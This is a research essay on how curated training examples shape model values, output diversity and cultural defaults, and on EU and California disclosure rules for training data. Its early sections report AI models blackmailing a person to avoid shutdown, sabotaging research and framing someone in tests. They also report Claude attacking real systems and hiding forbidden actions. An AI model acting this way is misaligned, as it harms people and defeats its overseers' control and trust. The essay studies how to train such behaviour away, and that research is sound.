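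In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team reports that trying to prevent a bad habit by removing the demonstrations that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The team filtered rollouts, which are recorded outputs from a model. The post discusses three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. A reviewer who finds nothing objectionable in a set of demonstrations therefore can't be sure that a model trained on it will be free of such traits.

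### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

WildChat and Alpaca changed models' positions by accident, but Anthropic has deliberately tried to teach its Claude models values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes which examples worked. The training was meant to correct the behaviour of earlier Claude models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model handles an organisation's email and finds messages showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

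Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the existing safety training had a gap because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, whereas in these tests the model acts by itself with tools such as email. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the earlier training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character.

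Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of demonstrations and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
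| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Every answer in the 15% set shows the AI behaving well, so examples of good conduct alone had surprisingly little effect. To get the better answers, the team gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote them, then removed the instruction before training. The best version of the instruction told Claude to oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The model trained on these answers learned to reason this way without the instruction.

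The advice set is the most interesting because it looks so little like the test. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Claude has no tools and faces no threat. Yet this set worked as well as one 28 times its size and led to the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test result without a similar improvement on the audit, so it could make a model look safer than it is.

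Claude wrote nearly all of this material, following *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. Claude Sonnet 4 turned sections of the document into scenarios, drafted the users' requests and answered them. It then reread each conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better. People chose the principles but left the model to interpret them in each case. Models trained on the answers without the final rewrite misbehaved at a rate of 19%, not much better than with no added training. The team used Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

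The team also had some success without demonstrations. It trained base models on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which fits with what Bhatia and colleagues and the Gemini team found about early training. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they hadn't fully taken on Claude's character.

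How far this applies to other values is uncertain. Few people defend blackmail, so the experiments don't show whether a small set of examples could spread a position on abortion. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and say they can't fully explain why some methods work better than others. The contrast between 15% and 3% is good evidence that reasons help, although the better answers may also have differed in length or tone.

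Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two posts were published seven months apart. Their accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious approach, training on copies of the test, also generalised badly. Still, Lindsey's remark is a reason to treat the advice set as a promising exception until other teams reproduce the result with other values.

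Some further evidence suggests that fixes can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 propose both the training method and the data for ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

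In that project, a model both wrote and chose the examples, and public benchmarks measured whether they worked. This is practical for deception, because people broadly agree on which answer is worse. For immigration, somebody would first have to decide how often a model should support it, oppose it or stay neutral.

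## Narrow demonstrations and similar answers

Chosen examples can affect how much a model's answers vary, as well as their content. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that language models from different companies give very similar answers, even to requests with no single right answer. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users' chats, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and looked closely at 25 of the more than 70 models they tested. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness.

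The researchers turned every answer into an embedding and compared each pair of answers that the same model gave to the same request. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means that two embeddings match completely. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

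### What counts as similar

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar a varied set of answers would be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of random answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But even two very different metaphors about time would be more alike than a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen, because they share a subject and usually a length and tone.

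Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison using answers from 43 of the original models. They looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified the ideas by having Claude Fable 5 label them and, separately, by clustering the embeddings. Half of these pairs had a similarity above 0.70 by one method and 0.72 by the other, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8. So two answers can pass the 0.8 threshold even though a reader would say they express different ideas.

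This doesn't explain all the similarity. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The fairer comparison may also be too lenient, because all of its answers came from models. If models share a style, their answers will look more alike than people's would, even when the ideas differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 mostly newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The figure for the original models was 90.2%. This finding comes from labelling the text of each answer, so it doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows what share of people would do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues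 ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use it because they suspected that most of the participants' answers came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues have reworded parts of their paper. They originally wrote that the time metaphors formed "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found weaving in only 3.3% of the answers they had from the original models. The caption now refers to "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot. Jiang and colleagues also now say that answers to different requests are "not a matched baseline". They had called for solutions in training, but now describe changes in how models pick their words as "an important part of the solution".

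The main measurements haven't changed, and Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within the mostly newer models they tested. The two teams disagree about how to interpret such a number. It seems safe to say that models often favour one answer, but not that they do so more than people.

### Three ways to train Olmo 3

Neither team varied the training data, so their results can't show where the similarity comes from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could get closer to a cause by using Olmo 3, because its developers release the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The versions they tested have seven billion parameters and come from one base model, but follow three lines of training:

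- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations that reason step by step before answering. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote them. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** learned from about 2.2 million demonstrations without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included several OpenAI models. It then went through the same two later stages, with somewhat different preference data.
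- **RL-Zero** skipped demonstrations and preference data. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following instructions and a general mix.

Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from school mathematics to short stories. Their main measure is semantic diversity:

D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all pairs of answers

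Here eᵢ is the embedding of answer i and cos is the cosine similarity. If all 16 answers have the same embedding, D is zero. They also calculated the Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all 16 are identical to 16 when they are unrelated. Two further measures cover how much the wording varies and how much the answers contradict one another. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, without the reasoning.

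The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers on average, as measured by the Vendi score, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But on stories, the Think line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user may therefore get two answers that differ in wording but not in content.

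Some of the largest losses were on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, the collection of prompts that Bhatia and colleagues also used, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues say this is because two teacher models can't represent the range of views such questions need. That is plausible, but they didn't measure which views disappeared. The Think model's answers to PRISM prompts still tended to contradict one another, more than the Instruct model's did. The Think model may have kept several positions and expressed them in similar prose, or it may just be inconsistent.

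Less variety can be acceptable if the stories are better. A language model acting as judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who wants one bedtime story is better off with the finished models, but a teacher whose students each ask for one may notice the repetition. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's.

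For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in diversity came from dropping wrong answers. On one coding test, it was more than 90%. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. So a fall in diversity can mean fewer mistakes or fewer good alternatives, depending on the task.

### How much the broader demonstrations helped

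The Instruct line's developers started from the Think model after it had been trained on its demonstrations, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on the Instruct demonstrations raised that to 62%. The two figures therefore don't show the results of training one base model on two different sets.

This is good evidence that demonstrations can restore variety as well as remove it. It doesn't show what the Instruct set would have done to a fresh base model. The loss might have been smaller than 38%, because there would have been no earlier damage to undo. It might also have been larger, because a model trained on two sets in turn may vary more than a model trained on either one alone.

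The two sets differ in subject matter and format as well as in their number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues tested part of this by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity hardly changed, so the reasoning step at the time of answering isn't what narrows the answers. The other differences remain possible explanations. The Instruct sources they name, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, also come from one company, so the Instruct set is broad only relative to the Think set.

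Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied answers to use more than two teachers. This seems sensible, but in Olmo 3 the benefit didn't last. DPO removed another 23 points from the Instruct line, which ended slightly less varied than Think. They conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety disappears more than how much is left at the end. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the composition of the data determines the collapse.

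*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that learning from demonstrations doesn't always narrow a model. Depending on the model and the data, its answers can end up less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning can move them towards the target from either side. One would expect this from maximum likelihood. If the demonstrations all sound alike, a model that matches them well will give answers that sound alike too.

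The Think line still shows that demonstrations alone can remove most of a model's variety, because it lost the 62% before any other post-training.

### Preference training as a rival cause

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO instead. The evidence comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on the base model Mistral 7B, for which copies from before and after each training stage are available. Liu asked each copy 200 questions ten times each, using TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. All ten answers fell into one group for no questions with the base model, three (1.5%) after demonstrations and eight (4.0%) after DPO.

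Demonstrations and DPO reduced the average number of groups per question by about the same amount, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. Liu also tested Tulu 3, which has a different training recipe. Demonstrations reduced its average from 9.46 to 9.02, and the later stages raised it again to 9.31. Only one question in 200 ended with a single group.

The grouping method may also miss some effects of demonstrations. Liu grouped answers by the pairs of letters they share, which detects similar wording better than similar meaning. In a larger test with another model, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions with this method and 79% with embeddings. The Olmo models' answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording, so the Zephyr demonstrations could have had an effect that this method didn't detect.

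The mathematics gives better reasons to suspect preference training. Suppose one joke earns a reward of 3 and another a reward of 2. A model trained to maximize its average reward should always tell the first joke, because telling the second at all lowers the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to this objective itself, which the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads a model to tell the two jokes in proportion to their rewards, 60% and 40% of the time.

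With the usual penalty, small differences in reward can still become large differences in output, as in the earlier example of two picture styles. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among the raters can be enough to create such a difference in reward.

The RL-Zero models seem to contradict this, because they kept 93% of their diversity without any penalty. But most of their rewards depended on passing a check, such as whether a program works. Many different answers pass, and if they all earn the same reward, training has no difference in reward to amplify. Human raters are less likely to give every acceptable story the same score. The choice of check also matters, since the versions trained to follow instructions kept 99% of their diversity and those trained on code kept 88%.

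### Raters' liking for the familiar

Raters may also prefer answers that resemble what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to findings in psychology that people like familiar things more and tend to trust text that is easy to process. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is. The second term uses the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical the text is, so a positive α means that typical text earns extra reward. Putting this into the formula for the ideal solution of preference training gives

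π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

β is again the strength of the penalty, and an exponent above 1 makes common answers more common. Suppose two equally good jokes have probabilities of 60% and 40%. With α at 0.57 and β at 1, training changes them to about 65% and 35%. With β at 0.1, they become 94% and 6%.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

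This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but the reason is less certain. Among equally correct answers, the clearer and better organised ones may also be more typical, so raters may be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate uses the average probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The joke example therefore shows how the mechanism works, but not how strong it is in practice.

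Jiang and colleagues collected judgements from 25 people for each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. A generator tuned on the reward models' scores therefore gets less reliable guidance on requests that have several good answers.

The format of a chat may also matter. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even when sampling with a lot of randomness. If researchers compare a chat model that uses a template with a base model that doesn't, they may attribute some of the template's effect to the training.

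These causes can easily operate together. Similar demonstrations reduce the range of answers that a model gives, and preference training then favours some of the remaining answers. In the Think line, DPO had little variety left to remove. Developers who want varied answers would probably have to change both the demonstrations and the preference training.

### Asking for something else

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model answers can't fix the loss of variety on their own. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which tested only one such change, removing the reasoning. Other researchers have recovered some variety by changing the prompt.

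Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers and a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. Models tend to repeat California and Texas when asked directly to name a US state. With verbalized sampling, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity.

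Verbalized sampling seems to help because it asks for several answers at once, which users can do without any special method. The probabilities it also asks for may not be needed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does no better than simply asking for all the answers. In one test on simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%.

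Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a single metaphor, for example by telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and choose something else. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, these prompts cut the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and more of the answers were impossible to classify. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

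A user may also want a particular view that the model doesn't normally express. Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided training makes such a view harder to get. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each matching one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 for each side of six divides, using examples that always favoured that side. The test questions were new, and some were about work and family, which the training examples never covered.

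Early in training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. With more training, they became worse at taking the other side when told to. A model trained on individualism would choose the individualist answer even when instructed to put the group first. The effect appeared with demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning, though the team didn't try every method on every model.

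The models mostly failed to follow the instruction on questions where they also couldn't tell which answer matched which view, so refusal wasn't the main problem. The team then trained the Llama models briefly on questions that asked only for this match. Afterwards, the models recognised the views and followed instructions over 90% of the time, up from near zero, and mostly kept their trained default. Some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the two kinds of question, but the result suggests that a model can have a firm default without losing the ability to give other answers.

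The experiment was deliberately extreme, with every example taking the same side. Real demonstrations are more mixed, like the WildChat answers that made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral, so these results don't show how much any public chatbot has lost. The opposing view also lasted longer in written answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

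Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect the default mix of views during reward training. The developer sets a target mix q, and training penalises the model for departing from it. If ordinary reward training would produce the mix p, the ideal result is

new share of a view ∝ p^(1−a) · q^a

where a runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would lead to 95% of answers on one side and 5% on the other, and the target is an even split. With a at 0.5, the result is about 81% and 19%. In two early experiments, the method moved a model's stances closer to the target on one cultural divide while the model learned to favour one side of another.

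### Indian and American writers

The answers a model gives most often can also get into what people write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random group of 65 participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing tab.

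The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess the writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the email asking for leave, accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Such emails rarely mention things like biryani or Christmas, so the suggestions probably changed people's style as well as their subjects.

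With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards that of unaided Americans, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards that of unaided Indians. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. In the published examples, an Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one who used suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

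The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Among the Indian participants, nearly the same share picked Christmas without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). Three texts named sushi as a favourite food, all written with suggestions. The researchers accept that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Their statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the similarity results, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though all the pairs come from the same 118 people.

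On average, accepted suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42% in the Americans'. Part of the added similarity is therefore similarity among GPT-4o's own suggestions, and the participants may not have changed how they write. To find out, the researchers would have had to give the same people another task afterwards without suggestions. People also had a practical reason to accept the suggestions, since the Indian participants took about three minutes per text with them and more than four and a half without.

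The researchers found that GPT-4o started with western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the text mentioned something Indian, whether or not they told it to give American suggestions. The experiment can't show whether the western default came from OpenAI's demonstrations, from its raters or from the web text that GPT-4o learned from first, which presumably mentions Christmas far more often than Diwali.

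## What developers record and disclose about their chosen examples

To find out why GPT-4o suggests Christmas before Diwali, an outsider would need to know who wrote OpenAI's demonstrations, who rated the model's answers and what the company told them to prefer. OpenAI published much of this for InstructGPT in 2022. It publishes only general statements about its newest models, even though the European Union and California now require developers to summarise their training data.

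### Datasheets and data statements

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that people who make datasets do the same. Their list has more than fifty questions, from why someone made the dataset to who maintains it. A few concern selection and the people who did it:

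- "is it a sample (not necessarily random) of instances from a larger set?"
- "what was the sampling strategy"
- "Who was involved in the data collection process" and "how were they compensated"
- "Was the “raw” data saved"

Even the simpler questions can help. If Schuhmann had filled in the line for the number of items, he would probably have noticed that his announcement and his published file gave different sizes for LAION-Logos.

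None of the questions from Gebru and colleagues directly covers what the raters had to look for, how often they disagreed or what score an item had to reach. A developer could mention these under "mechanisms or procedures", but could also leave them out. Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on a set of face photographs and a set of texts for sentiment analysis, where most labels have a right answer. Choosing preferred pictures often has no right answer, so the raters' instructions and disagreements matter more.

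Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, also in 2018. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a data statement covers the variety of language in the set and the demographics of its speakers. Gebru and colleagues add that Bender and Friedman saw value in recording the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who label the data. John David Pressman gave this kind of information when he warned that his Discord raters were largely Western, educated and rich. With such information about a set of demonstrations, a reader would know whose idea of a good answer the model is imitating.

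Both proposals are voluntary, and the wording of the questions affects the answers. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to skip those about law and ethics when they were grouped together. The researchers therefore spread these through the list. They also reworded questions that people could answer with a yes or no.

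### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but enforcement started a year later, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

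The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, so in principle it includes exemplar datasets, but the required detail depends on their size. Providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as images. If a developer trained on 1.1 billion public images, the number used to train Emu, a public fine-tuning set would have to be named only if it had more than about 33 million images. Emu's 2,000 fine-tuning images changed the look of its output, but a public set of that size would need only a general description.

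Other parts of the template also require little disclosure about how data was selected. The Commission says it wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Providers that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate their "general approach" to choosing that part. Those that paid people to label data must describe the data but not the people. Providers must also name the models on the market that generated their synthetic data, but not models that only clean or enrich data, which probably exempts a model that grades pages or pictures. A section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes "data selection practices".

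A filter's reference texts could fall entirely outside the rules, because a developer who uses Wikipedia only to train a quality classifier, and not the language model itself, could argue that Wikipedia isn't training content. Yet one of the Commission's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, which is hard to do without knowing what a filter removed.

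Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, respectively, just before enforcement began.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared in September, the day before the model reached the European market. It is seven pages long and mentions filtering for quality six times without defining quality. Under human-made data, OpenAI gives the example of working with "experienced professionals" to create material about real-world office tasks, but doesn't say how many there were, where they came from or what instructions they had. The template requires a list of the most heavily scraped web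 domains, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The summary is more specific about synthetic data, some of which came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anyone tracing the source of GPT-6 Astra's preferences would therefore have to trace the preferences of those models too.

### California's twelve items

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems released since 2022, including free ones, to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items the summary must include. Three come close to covering how developers chose the data: the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, and whether the developer cleaned or processed the data and why. A developer could probably satisfy the last two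 by stating that it gave pictures aesthetic scores and removed the low-scoring ones to improve quality, without disclosing whose taste the scores reflect.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset", but legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary". The firm interprets the change as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary.

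xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state in the last days of December 2025. It argued that the law violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. As Brittain (2026) reports in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

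PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad and without details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together and lists "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their filings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

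The table shows how far a datasheet and the two laws go on the choices behind an exemplar dataset.

| Information | Datasheet (voluntary) | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | What they are and where they came from | Names of large public sets, general descriptions of most others | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Who selected or rated them | Yes, with their pay | No | No |
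| Their instructions | Not directly | No | No |
| Threshold | Sampling strategy | General approach, for partly used large public sets | Only whether and why the developer processed the data |
| Rejected material | Whether the maker kept the raw data | Only general measures against illegal content | No |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that ten of its indicators concern data, including size, composition, processing and curation. They see value in comparing companies this way but find it unclear what better disclosure on each indicator is supposed to achieve. This matters for chosen examples because a developer could fully disclose the size of a fine-tuning set without revealing the preferences that guided the choice of examples.

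### A short record for an exemplar dataset

A record designed for example datasets could fit on one page. Each of the eight items below would reveal a problem that researchers have already found, usually only after a lot of work.

| Item | What to write down | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the set removes defects or sets a style | SeFi-Image's rule on political sensitivity, listed beside watermarks as if both were defects |
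| Source | Where the examples came from, including any models that made them | Caution that WildChat's answers seem to carry over from GPT-3.5 |
| Selectors and pay | How many people or models chose, who they were, how much each did and for what pay | A few enthusiasts with great influence, like the fifty volunteers who helped rate about 30% of the LAION predictor's training images |
| Instructions | The exact wording | Raters who are asked about image quality but partly judge the face |
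| Agreement | How often raters agreed, and what the developer dropped because they didn't | Loss of divisive pictures, as under HPSv3's 95% rule |
| Threshold | The minimum score and the version of the scorer | A score of 5 that 43% of images exceeded on one version of LAION's predictor and about a quarter on the next |
| Share kept | The pass rate for each group or style | A filter with no rule about style that removes all the abstract paintings |
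| Tested effect | What changed in the outputs, including variety and style | The loss of legible text in MOSS-Image's filtering test |

Pay is on the list because it affects who takes part and how long they spend on each item. It can also reveal poor treatment. Shen and colleagues point to reports of Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material without job security, and they want disclosure laws to cover such work explicitly.

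Developers already have most of this information. Dai and colleagues described Emu's purpose, filters and instructions in an ordinary research paper. The two items that would take significant work are the share of candidate examples kept and the tested effect of the chosen examples on the model.

Developers can report the share of examples kept in each category as a short list of numbers. Taylor and colleagues published the counts needed to make such a list for LAION's predictor on WikiArt. At a threshold of 6, the predictor keeps 39% of Realist paintings, 38% of Impressionist ones, 9% of Cubist ones, 2% of Pop Art and 0.3% of Abstract Expressionism. A developer who saw those numbers before training might still choose that threshold, but would know that it isn't neutral between styles.

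Nobody has to label billions of pictures for this. Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 10,000 pictures in one style and 2% of them pass. The standard error of that share is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0014

so the true figure very likely lies within about 0.3 percentage points of 2%. Shares for groups of people are harder to measure. As Gebru and colleagues point out, dataset makers often lack demographic information, sometimes because collecting it would invade people's privacy. Automatic labels aren't a safe substitute, since the detector for African American Language made many mistakes. A record should therefore give the method and its error rate along with the share.

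Testing the examples' effect takes more resources than documenting any other item because it requires a controlled training comparison. For a pre-training filter, testing on small models is better than not testing at all, provided the record gives the models' size.

### What outsiders can learn about Olmo 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Olmo 3's developers release the post-training data, so outsiders can fill in much of the record themselves. The names of the two models that wrote the Think demonstrations are public. Karouzos and colleagues also give the approximate number of preference pairs, 200,000 for the Think line and 260,000 for the Instruct line, and report that GPT models judged some of the Instruct pairs. Because the data are open, the researchers could check for overlap between the training examples and the tests by searching for shared runs of 13 words. Overlap was negligible for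 nine of the fifteen test sets and between 7% and 30% for the other six.

Other researchers could go further by classifying the stance of every answer about immigration, as Bhatia and colleagues did for WildChat and Alpaca, or by removing one source and training the model again. Karouzos and colleagues have already measured how much variety each stage of training removed.

Some information would still be available only if the developers wrote it down. A preference pair shows which answer won, but not what the judge was told to look for or whether a second judge would have agreed. A finished set also can't show what share of the candidates was kept unless the developers save the rejected ones. Other companies' models wrote the Think answers, so some of the people whose judgement shaped those answers worked at those companies, and Olmo 3's record is incomplete wherever the records for those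 models are.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Taylor and colleagues quote a single sentence from Stability AI about the training data, which describes "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". It does not identify the model that made the synthetic data, the filter, the threshold or the people whose ratings were used. The description could apply equally to a model trained mostly on pictures that passed LAION's predictor or to one whose developers never used it.

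Outsiders can still study the finished model. In one test, Stable Diffusion 3.5's output degraded less than that of four other editing models over repeated rounds of editing. But outsiders can't trace that result to the training data. They could trace a good deal for the first Stable Diffusion, because LAION had published the web addresses, captions and scores of its training images.

Shen and colleagues distinguish written descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which can mean checking whether one item is included, seeing a sample or seeing everything. A description can be enough to show what a developer did to improve quality, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole set to judge whether the dataset represents society or a group of customers. Olmo 3's post-training data meet that standard. OpenAI's seven pages on GPT-6 Astra do not, and they explain little more about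 selection than Stability AI's sentence does.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and unread documents

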